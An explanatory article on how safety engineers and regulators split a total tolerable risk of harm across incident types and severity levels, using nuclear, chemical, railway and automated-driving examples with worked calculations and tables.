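# Splitting a total acceptable risk budget across incident types and severity levels

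## What a risk budget is

A risk budget is a fixed total of tolerated harm, stated as a frequency, which engineers or regulators divide among its possible causes. For a chemical plant, the total might be one death of a neighbour in 10,000 years of operation, split among fires, burst tanks and toxic leaks. Versions exist for aircraft, railways, nuclear sites, process plants and, more recently, self-driving cars. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for automated driving, describes its norm as a "budget of acceptable frequencies" for incidents of different severity.

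### Tolerating a frequency of harm

"Tolerable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set the usage in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to try to reduce it. An acceptable risk is one people are prepared to take more or less as it is. A risk budget sets the upper limit of tolerable risk, so a company that stays within it may still have to reduce its risk further.

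Familiar risks give a sense of scale for these small numbers. HSE put the yearly chance of death by lightning in Britain at 1 in 10 million, and of death from a gas fire or explosion at home at 1 in a million. Someone who rock climbs alone for five hours every weekend has a yearly risk of about 1 in 100. Road traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year at the time, or roughly 1 in 10,000 inhabitants.

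A risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year across a million people comes to about 100 deaths a year. Whoever sets such a limit accepts those deaths in advance without knowing who will die. Warg and colleagues concede that this may seem controversial, since a stated limit amounts to permission to kill and injure a certain number of people per hour of operation. They reply that existing car safety standards already permit this implicitly through rating schemes, where weak points are harder to see. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

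### Risk, hazard, incident and exposure

Risk in this field is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) use this technical definition in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, taking it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety terms. Harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is, from a bruise to many deaths. Frequency is how often the event happens for a given amount of activity.

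A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes hazard, the potential for harm, from risk, the chance that somebody suffers that harm in a stated way. A tank of flammable liquid is the same hazard in a desert as in a town, but the risk to people is very different.

Nolte and colleagues describe the path from hazard to harm as a chain in which a fault or design weakness appears, the system is somewhere that makes it dangerous, nobody and nothing regains control, and someone gets hurt. Each link has a rate or probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's brakes weaken once in 10,000 hours of driving, a pedestrian is in the way on 1 in 100 of those occasions, and the car then fails to avoid the pedestrian 1 time in 10. Such collisions happen at a rate of 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 per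 hour, or once in 10 million hours. An engineer can lower this rate at any link, by building better brakes or by having the car drive more slowly near pedestrians.

An accident is an event that causes injury, such as a collision. Warg and colleagues use "incident" more broadly, for any unwanted traffic event, including a car passing a pedestrian too fast and too close without touching anyone. An incident type is a category of incidents that receives a share of the budget, such as low-speed collisions with pedestrians.

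The exposure unit is what the frequency is counted against. HSE used the year for risks that people bear all the time, such as lightning, and kilometres or journeys for travel. Chemical engineers have counted deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is about the combined working hours of 1,000 people over their whole careers. The choice of unit changes what a limit permits. A limit of one collision in 10 million hours permits one collision in 25,000 years for a private car driven 400 hours a year. It permits one in 2,000 years for a driverless taxi on the road 5,000 hours a year, and five a year for a fleet of 10,000 such taxis. Shares in different units must be converted to the same unit before they can be added.

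### Why the sum needs its own limit

Take a plant that can kill a neighbour in twenty distinct ways. The tolerated total is 1 in 10,000 per year. The owner works through the list and holds each cause to 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times stricter than the total, so every item on the list looks comfortable. But

20 × 1/100,000 = 1/5,000 per year,

which is twice the total limit. To respect the total with equal shares, each cause would have to stay at or below 1 in 200,000. With unequal shares, a cause that is hard to suppress might get half the budget, 1 in 20,000, and the other nineteen would then have to make do with about 1 in 380,000 each.

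Another defect of limiting only individual items is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the list. A leak with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 fails a limit of 1 in 100,000. If it is listed as two equally frequent causes, a leak on the day shift and a leak on the night shift, both pass, although nothing in the plant has changed. A limit on the total avoids this because the sum stays the same however the list is divided.

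Something similar can happen in car safety. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers give each top-level safety requirement one of a few integrity ratings, and the parts that serve the requirement inherit its rating. Warg and colleagues point out that thousands of software elements can in theory inherit an A rating from one requirement, while the manufacturer still claims A for the whole. The standard rests on an unstated assumption that designs are simple enough for this not to matter. They argue that this assumption is far from evident for an automated driving system.

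The opposite mistake is to apply a limit meant for the total to one item. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), consultants to hazardous industries, define individual risk as the total risk to one person from all the hazards that person faces. They stress that the published criteria are maximums for all hazards together. A company must therefore scale them down before applying them to a single scenario, because otherwise each scenario could use the whole budget.

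Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, reasoned that any reactor in a programme could cause a major accident, so what matters is the combined risk from all of them. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across all the modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had backed away from a limit on the whole programme, because nobody knew how many reactors there would be or how safe future designs would prove, and decisions would be made one station at a time, perhaps by competing companies. HSE applied a limit to each plant instead. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, gives the figure from HSE's document as once in 100,000 years for an event that kills a hundred to several hundred people. Twenty reactors that each just met that figure would have a combined risk of 1 in 5,000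 a year, as in the plant example, which is twice what HSE had called just tolerable in 1988. A limit per plant is easier to administer, but it doesn't cap the total risk unless the number of plants is also fixed.

Within a single site, ONR sets levels for both individual accidents and their combined risk. Its principles for inspectors, last revised in January 2020, set a level of 1 in 10,000 a year for any single accident that would give a worker a radiation dose above 2,000 millisieverts, which can be fatal. They set the same level for a worker's total risk of death from all accidents on the site. One accident at its limit could use up the entire total if the dose were fatal and the worker were always present, so ONR asks for a check on the total, especially where single accidents come close to their own limits. Most of these levels are guides to judgement and have no legal force.

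ONR keeps a limit on single accidents as well as on the total because the total depends on assumptions about how often workers are in the danger area, and a site can make its total look good by assuming that they are mostly elsewhere. The single-accident limit assumes the worker is present, so a site can meet it only by preventing the accident or protecting against it. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps separate levels for any single accident and for the total in each band of dose, and has a further total for accidents that kill 100 people or more. ONR closed its consultation on the draft in September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

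### When frequencies may be added

The sum in the plant example is legitimate because it adds frequencies, and frequencies of distinct event types add exactly. If events of type 1 happen on average λ₁ times a year, events of type 2 λ₂ times, and so on, then events of any type happen on average

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

times a year. The types need not be independent of one another. The one condition is that each event falls under a single type, since an event listed under two types enters the sum twice. Warg and colleagues therefore ask for incident types that exclude one another and together cover every conceivable incident.

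Probabilities behave differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, cites "probability" and "frequency" in its 2013 glossary of risk terms as an example of similar terms that differ in meaning and that people sometimes misuse. A frequency can be any positive number, such as two a year. A probability cannot exceed 1, and for two events A and B that can both happen in the same year,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

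Adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the sum is an upper bound on the chance that at least one of the events happens. For rare, independent events the error is negligible. With twenty causes at a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the sum is 0.0002 and the exact answer is about 0.00019998. With twenty causes at 1 in 10 each, the sum is 2, which can't be a probability, and the exact answer is about 0.88. The error is on the safe side for someone who has to show that a limit holds, because if the sum is below the limit, the true probability for the listed causes is too. The sum doesn't account for causes missing from the list.

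Overlap also matters when the causes share a trigger. Suppose one earthquake, expected once in 100,000 years, would set off all twenty accidents at the plant, and nothing else would. The chance of a bad year is then only 1 in 100,000, but the average frequency of accidents is still 1 in 5,000 a year because all twenty happen on the same day. A plant where the accidents happen one at a time could have the same average, so both plants could meet the same limit on the average number of accidents. A separate limit on very large events would distinguish them, which is one practical reason to grade harm by severity.

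### Dividing first or adding up afterwards

Every scheme for dividing a risk budget involves the same few decisions, whether or not anyone writes them down. Someone must set the total and divide severity into classes, each with its own limit, because a limit on deaths does not limit lesser injuries. Someone must also list the items that will receive shares. Industries differ most in what they list, which may be types of incident, single accident scenarios, technical subsystems or groups of people. An item left off the list has no share but still adds to the total risk. The scheme also needs a rule for dividing the budget, which may give equal shares or larger shares to the causes that cost most to suppress. Finally, someone must prove that each share is kept, often for events so rare that the system will never produce enough of them to measure their frequency.

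Allocation in the strict sense fixes each source's share of the budget before the system exists, so that each design team has a number to work to. The alternative is to wait until there is a design to analyse, then estimate the risk from each source, add the estimates and compare the total with the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this risk aggregation, meaning that the risks from various contributors are combined into one picture.

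Adding up the risks afterwards has the advantage of using an actual design. Its weakness, according to IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, is that analysts do not model all contributors with equal realism. They may model one hazard in detail and use a pessimistic bound for another. Suppose the limit is 10 in 100,000 a year, and analysts put fire at 8 in 100,000 on pessimistic assumptions and everything else at a realistic 3. The total of 11 exceeds the limit. If a realistic figure for fire were 1, the total would be only 4, and the owner would be about to spend money on the wrong hazard.

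Shares fixed in advance are guesses about what each team can achieve, so some will be too small and others will go partly unused. Somebody must then move budget between items without raising the total, which is possible only if the people who hold the shares answer to a common authority.

In practice regulators mix the two. ONR used allocation when it derived its limits for a single nuclear facility from its limit for the whole site. A facility that just meets its limits exposes the most affected neighbour to a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of the site limit, so roughly ten such facilities fit within it even if the same neighbour bears the full risk from each. Most safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that a facility is safe, cover only the facility's own limits. When an operator adds a major new source of risk, ONR wants the total for the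 whole site recalculated.

### The question about AI

It is an open question whether anyone could budget the harm from deployed AI systems in this way. Such a budget would be split among three kinds of risk. AI failure is harm from a system that does its task badly or acts in an unintended way, when no user is malicious and people can still stop the system. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. If a person deliberately released a system that nobody could then stop, the event would be both misuse and loss of control, so the budget would need a rule for counting it only once.

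## Setting the total and the limit for each severity level

The usual way to set a total risk budget is to start from a risk people already live with, such as the toll of human driving, the accident record of an older railway or the death rate of healthy children. For automated cars, the death limits derived from these starting points differ more than tenfold.

### Comparison with human drivers

Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated system cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) quotes a German government ethics commission, which held that licensing automated vehicles is not justifiable unless they promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving.

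Laws differ on which human drivers automated vehicles are compared with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping has a similar standard. Nolte and colleagues compared these laws and found the German rules inconsistent. One passage requires that automated vehicles add no significant danger beyond what is typical of local traffic. Another requires them to be safer than human-driven vehicles, and others, read literally, permit no danger to life. Accident statistics describe average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so a manufacturer that has to match careful drivers must estimate how many recorded accidents they would have avoided.

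*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW quantified the comparison for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper grades harm on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which accident researchers use to rate injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). In the paper's simplified version, light injuries start at 1, severe injuries at 3 and fatal injuries at 5.

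Their example uses invented figures of 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ (a billion) hours of manual driving. The human rate for severe injury or worse is then

(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about one in 6.7 million hours. The same calculation gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any injury or death, and 10⁻⁸ for death alone. At each of these levels BMW requires that

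k × (rate with the system) < (rate with human drivers),

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The example leaves k open. If k were 2, the system could cause severe or fatal injuries at a rate of up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and deaths at up to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Each severity level includes all worse injuries, which simplifies the injury models. A faster collision is always more likely to cause some injury, but above a certain speed it is less likely to cause a light one, because the injury is more likely to be severe. If a limit covered only light injuries, a system could get closer to meeting it by colliding with people at higher speeds.

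The human baseline has to come from the conditions in which the system will drive. For a system that drives only in slow traffic jams, a baseline from all roads could set the limit far too high. Werling and colleagues note that narrowing a system's operating conditions may make the limit stricter, if people have fewer accidents in those conditions. Narrowing the conditions also leaves less data. With only ten deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true death rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 10⁹ hours, and a safety factor of 2 only just covers that error. The 900 casualties of all kinds give the overall rate to within about 7 per cent. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warned in 2024 guidance for manufacturers that accident databases differ in how they record severity and are hard to break down by driving conditions.

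BMW also leaves out collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that its system cannot prevent. Unless the human figures leave out the same kind of collision, the comparison will favour BMW's system.

Even a sound comparison of averages can hide harm to particular people. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses the term "risk hot spots" for concentrations of risk, for example on vulnerable groups or in accidents where the car breaks traffic law. It predicts that hot spots would make the public less willing to accept automated cars, even if the cars had a positive risk balance. This could happen if automated cars halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians than human drivers do.

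### Comparison with an existing system or with natural mortality

Railway engineers use a more general version of the comparison, known as GAMAB from the French for "generally at least as good as". It requires a new system's total risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent system whose risk people already accept. The new system may therefore do worse on one hazard if it does better on others. GAMAB is one of the principles in EN 50126, a European railway safety standard.

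GAMAB makes it hard to introduce new technology. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus data showing that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. Regulators who applied GAMAB strictly from the first flight would have grounded every generation. Junietz and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles should enter the market under close monitoring, because waiting for proof of safety could lead to more deaths. The argument is persuasive where accidents lead to quick improvements, as they do in aviation. But the benefit goes to later passengers, and the people who die in the early years don't share in it.

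Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), another principle in EN 50126, does not require comparison with an older system. It starts from the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about 10 years. A person's risk of death from a single technical system may be at most one twentieth of that rate. From recent mortality figures, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, or 1 in 400,000, which implies a death rate of about 1 in 20,000 a year at that age.

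The factor of one twentieth already allocates risk, because it allows for people being exposed to several technical systems at once. If twenty systems each used their full share, together they would double a 10-year-old's risk of death. However, nobody keeps a register of these systems, so nothing prevents their number from exceeding twenty. The limit also depends on mortality rates, which EN 50126 took from the 1980s. As fewer children die, the limit becomes stricter even if the technology stays the same.

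MEM gives the same limit whether or not a person chose the risk, but people accept more risk when they choose it. Junietz and colleagues summarise research in which people accepted almost unlimited risk in activities they chose, such as climbing. The accepted risk of death per year was about 1 in 100,000 at work, 1 in 1 million for train and aircraft passengers, and 1 in 10 million for neighbours of chemical or nuclear plants. If limits followed this pattern, a pedestrian would have a stricter limit than the person who bought the automated car and benefits from it.

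### Limits on the risk to one person

The British approach sets limits that depend on who bears the risk. It grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In the inquiry's 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk, and he wanted them to be based on public opinion. HSE published such levels for nuclear power and later extended the approach to other industries.

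In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE put the upper limit at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It regarded a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major accident hazards at chemical sites, reduced the ALARP test to two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why have you not done it? The operator has to adopt a sensible improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk is above the upper limit, the operator has to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

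This approach sets a maximum for the budget but no fixed target. The operator can divide the maximum of 1 in 10,000 among the hazards at the start, but how far below its share each hazard should go depends on what improvements would cost, which becomes clear only once there is a design. A positive risk balance sets a target from the start but gives no reason to improve further once the system has beaten it.

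### The European Union's indicative figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative total of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, for bringing such vehicles to market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

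The footnote's figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. JRC notes that these data do not account for careful drivers or the latest technology, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider both where data exist. JRC also notes that the public is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and suggests raising the criteria over time.

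An average across all EU traffic can be far too lenient a limit for a particular use. In BMW's example, human drivers cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour in motorway jams. Under a limit of 10⁻⁷, an automated system in the same jams could kill ten times as many people as the drivers it replaced. That system would meet the figure in the footnote but fail the regulation's test of unreasonable risk.

The figure is still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. Its main purpose was to add requirements for cars that park themselves, so that manufacturers could sell them in unlimited numbers. Until then, driverless vehicles came under a small-series scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. Because a per-hour limit permits more deaths as the fleet grows, that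 cap also held down the number of deaths permitted.

### From the single vehicle to the fleet

Fraunhofer IKS's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a proposal from a German research institute, starts from this effect. A limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks very strict to the owner of one car. But if a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars with a driver assistance system and each uses the system for 1,000 hours over its life, the expected number of deaths is

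100,000 × 1,000 hours × 10⁻⁹ per hour = 0.1.

If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. Fraunhofer IKS argues that this is inconsistent with the record of mature safety-critical systems in cars, and that positive risk balance, GAMAB, MEM and ALARP all have the same defect. Under its alternative, ENFLI ("effectively no fleet incidents"), the manufacturer should make a critical event so improbable that nobody would expect one in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime.

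The published outline of ENFLI does not state how small the probability must be. If the manufacturer in the example aimed for 1 per cent, the limit would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than before. If the fleet were also ten times as large, the limit would be about 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

That dependence on fleet size causes the same problem as dividing a list more finely. Ten manufacturers with 100,000 cars each could all meet the 1 per cent target, yet the chance of at least one event among their million cars would be about 10 per cent. ENFLI limits the risk that one manufacturer faces an incident, which matters to a company worried about recalls and lawsuits. Capping the harm on the road would require a total across all fleets.

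A fleet without incidents also does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. At the human rate in BMW's example, human driving would cause one death on average over the same 100 million hours. A system that kept to 10⁻⁹ per hour would prevent nine tenths of that harm and still fail the 1 per cent target. If the manufacturer then withheld it, people would keep driving themselves and deaths would continue at the human rate.

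The following table converts the figures above to deaths per hour. For limits on a person's yearly risk, it assumes that the person spends 400 hours a year in the car.

| Starting point | Published figure | Deaths per hour | Deaths expected in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 |
| EU indicative figure | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
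| Human drivers in BMW's example | 10 in 10⁹ hours | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| MEM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million per person per year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.25 |
| Rate that ENFLI's proponents find too lenient | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because a limit per person applies to one individual, here the sole occupant, while a rate per hour of operation includes everyone the vehicle kills. The comparison also assumes 400 hours of riding a year. For somebody who rides 2,000 hours a year, the same yearly limit allows only a fifth of the risk per hour.

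A person's yearly risk from flying also depends on how often they fly. Junietz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 10 million flights. Someone who flies twice a year has a 1 in 5 million chance each year of being on an aircraft that has a fatal accident. For someone who flies 20 times, the chance is 1 in 500,000, which Junietz and colleagues rate as similar to the yearly risk from driving on motorways. Airlines can meet a limit per flight for both passengers but may still exceed a yearly limit per person for the one who flies more.

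### Separate limits for each severity

The simplest way to handle severity is to give each consequence class, or band of severity, its own limit, as BMW does for its three levels of injury. Aviation does this too, and according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the limit for a failure is inversely proportional to the severity of its worst credible effect. A minor failure, which might cause passengers some discomfort or slightly reduce safety margins, may occur at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

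Separate limits prevent a manufacturer from offsetting extra deaths with fewer bruises. They also rule out trades that most people would welcome, because a system that prevented most deaths but caused a few more light injuries would fail. Each limit also needs its own evidence, which is scarcest for deaths because they are rare.

### Curves for accidents of different size

For plants where one accident can kill many people, a few severity classes are too coarse, so analysts draw a continuous line instead. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed such a line for nuclear reactors in 1967. His graph plotted the frequency of a release against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and only accidents below the line were acceptable. The line fell steeply enough that a release ten times larger had to be more than ten times rarer.

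Later curves for societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, count deaths instead of iodine. These F-N curves plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* gave one point for such a curve: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's guidance for chemical sites extended this point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so the limit on F(N) falls tenfold when N rises tenfold. A steeper slope expresses aversion to large accidents. The table compares HSE's line with a line of slope −2 through the same point.

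| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

If an accident kills one person every 100 years at one plant and 100 people every 10,000 years at another, both plants average 0.01 deaths a year and lie exactly on the line of slope −1. With a slope of −2, the first plant is well below the limit and the second has twice the permitted frequency.

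People disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight. One argument against it is that a hundred victims of one explosion have lost no more than a hundred victims of separate accidents. In its favour, HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among the concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. HSE's guidance still favoured the average number of deaths per year, because research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight in the calculation. HSE's policy at the time was also not to enforce reductions on grounds of societal risk alone.

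Adding up F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on along an F-N curve gives the average number of deaths a year, because an accident that kills three people counts once in each of the first three terms. For HSE's line, with accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, the sum is 0.075 deaths a year. This agrees with the guidance, where the tolerable region ends at 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years.

Reducing the curve to this one number loses information. For example, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 2,000 years averages 0.05 deaths a year, which is within the limit of 0.075. But the curve's limit for an accident of that size is once in 10,000 years, and the plant's accident frequency is five times that limit.

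### Weights that merge the classes

The other way to handle severity is to convert every kind of harm into one unit and limit the sum. In European railway statistics, a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death. Junietz and colleagues likewise treat each level of severity as ten times worse than the one below, but note that there is no standard way to choose the weights.

ENFLI weights dangerous malfunctions, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It counts violations of safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements in ISO 26262. In the simplest version, violating a goal with the highest integrity rating, D, counts as one event. Each step down the scale divides the weight by ten, so a violation at the lowest rating, A, counts as a thousandth of an event.

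Fraunhofer IKS acknowledges that the ratings are imperfect weights. Engineers often assign them for the worst case, while ENFLI requires the average outcome, and two malfunctions with the same rating can differ greatly in how often they injure people. Experts may therefore adjust the weights. If they have no reasonable basis for a judgement, the method may be unusable. It also covers only hazardous behaviour that engineers can describe in ISO 26262 terms.

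The next table shows the effect of weights by comparing the human figures from BMW's illustration with two invented automated systems, each over 10⁹ hours. The weighted total counts a severe injury as a tenth of a death and a light injury as a hundredth.

| Harm in 10⁹ hours | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Severe injuries | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| Light injuries | 750 | 950 | 300 |
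| Severe injuries and deaths | 150 | 62 | 113 |
| All injuries and deaths | 900 | 1,012 | 413 |
| Weighted total, in deaths | 31.5 | 17.5 | 26 |

Both systems have a lower weighted total than human drivers, but System B kills three more people. The total doesn't reveal the extra deaths because System B causes so many fewer injuries, which offset them. Whether System B passes also depends on the weights. If a death counted as much as 50 severe injuries, and a severe injury still counted as much as 10 light ones, System B would fail, with a total of 15.6 compared with 14.3 for human drivers.

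With separate limits at BMW's three levels, both systems fail even before any safety factor is applied. System B exceeds the limit on deaths. System A prevents eight in ten deaths but fails because it causes 1,012 casualties of all kinds, compared with 900 for human drivers. A manufacturer could combine the two methods by keeping a separate limit on deaths and a weighted total across all severity levels. System A would then pass and System B would fail, but accepting System A would mean a rise in light injuries from 750 to 950.

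## Dividing the limits among incident types: automated driving

Once every severity level has its limit, someone has to divide the limits among the events that cause harm. Car engineers have usually started from a list of hazards. Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated vehicles, argued in 2020 that this is a poor starting point for a self-driving car. Their quantitative risk norm divides the limits among incident types instead.

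### The trouble with listing hazards

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a vehicle function can malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. They rate every combination for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could still prevent the accident). Fixed tables in the standard convert these into an integrity rating. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard does not state what level of risk is acceptable under the integrity ratings, or how much they require risk to be reduced. Engineers therefore can't use the ratings as shares of a total acceptable risk.

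The list of situations is manageable for a driver-assistance function because the driver expects only a few things of it. An automated driving system must handle whatever happens on the road. Warg and colleagues consider the number of relevant situations practically infinite unless the system operates under very narrow conditions, so nobody could show that the list is complete. Koopman and Widen (2024) likewise find that the terms in industry standards focus on specifically identified hazards and assume human supervision, so they are poorly suited to driverless cars in open traffic.

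Exposure causes a different problem. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², well below what drivers expect on dry asphalt. For a human-driven car, engineers can look up how often drivers need to brake harder than that. For an automated car, the frequency depends on how the car is designed to drive. If developers program it to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable for passengers, it will drive in a way that seldom requires 4 m/s². Warg and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, because engineers need the frequency before they can design the system that determines it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to an earlier study, which measured exposure by having experienced human drivers follow a set route.

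The brake fault also shows why hazards are hard to define. Weak brakes endanger a human driver who expects strong ones. An automated car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down and keep its distance, so the danger comes from weak brakes that the car hasn't detected.

Finally, an analysis at the design stage uses a single frequency for snow, or for pedestrians running into the road, although both vary with time and place. Warg and colleagues expect this to make designs too cautious. They would rather let the car adapt its driving to current local information.

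### Consequence classes and incident types

Warg and colleagues give an example norm with six consequence classes, each with its own limit. Three are for injuries, from light ones to deaths, and three are for lesser consequences, such as dented bodywork or a scare that forces another road user into an emergency manoeuvre. People will tolerate lesser consequences more often, so those classes have higher limits. Warg and colleagues suggest no figures because they consider how safe is safe enough to be an open question. The upper bound on the limits is a political matter of what society and customers will accept.

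The incident types then receive shares of these limits. Warg and colleagues set two conditions for a good incident type. Engineers must be able to work out how much it contributes to each consequence class, and it must correspond to something they can design for. Separating pedestrian collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would be too fine, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia, who are more likely to die if a car hits them, would fail the second condition because no camera can recognise them.

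For vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, the paper defines three types:

- a near miss, in which the car comes within 1 metre of the person at more than 10 km/h without touching them
- a collision at less than 10 km/h, which causes light or moderate injuries
- a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h, which can also kill.

Each incident type has a contribution fraction for every class, which is the fraction of its incidents that end in that class. In the paper's example, 70 per cent of collisions below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. Warg and colleagues made these figures up and warn against using them in a real safety case.

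Write f₁, f₂, …, fₙ for the shares, the highest frequencies at which the n incident types may occur. Write cⱼₖ for the fraction of type k that ends in class j, and Fⱼ for the limit of class j. The car meets the norm if

cⱼ₁f₁ + cⱼ₂f₂ + … + cⱼₙfₙ < Fⱼ for every class j.

If one class exceeds its limit, the engineers must lower the share of at least one incident type that contributes to it. Lowering a type's share reduces the total in every class it contributes to, but makes the developers' task harder.

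### From shares to safety goals

Each incident type has one safety goal for the whole car. For example, collisions with vulnerable road users at less than 10 km/h must occur less often than f, the frequency limit for that type. This limit replaces the letter rating used in ISO 26262.

A goal of this kind lets developers choose how to meet it, whether by fitting better sensors, improving the brakes or making the car drive more slowly near pavements. It also covers every cause of a collision, whereas existing standards divide the causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and its companion ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian at dusk. Because the goals are numerical, engineers can use ordinary probability to calculate how well two mediocre sensors compensate for each other's errors.

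The drawback is that the goal gives developers few concrete design requirements. A traditional safety goal may state a minimum braking capacity or how quickly the car must react to a fault, but under the norm, engineers have to derive such figures themselves when they design the system.

*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the public report of the Swedish project behind the norm, points out that a manufacturer can keep the same limits for a whole range of vehicles and change only the shares. For example, a lorry needs longer to stop than a small car, so its maker might allow more rear-end collisions and fewer incidents of other types.

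### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 70/30 split. All rates are per 10⁹ hours of driving, and the limits are 1,000 light injuries, 200 severe injuries and 10 deaths. "Slow" means below 10 km/h, and "all others" means every other incident that injures someone. Each incident harms one person, so the fractions in each row add up to 100 per cent.

| Incident type | Share | Light injuries | Severe injuries | Deaths |
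|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pedestrian collisions | 400 | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| Fast pedestrian collisions | 18 | 3.6 (20%) | 9 (50%) | 5.4 (30%) |
| All others | 200 | 160 (80%) | 36 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
| Sum | 618 | 443.6 | 165 | 9.4 |
| Limit | – | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Part of the limit used | – | 44% | 82.5% | 94% |

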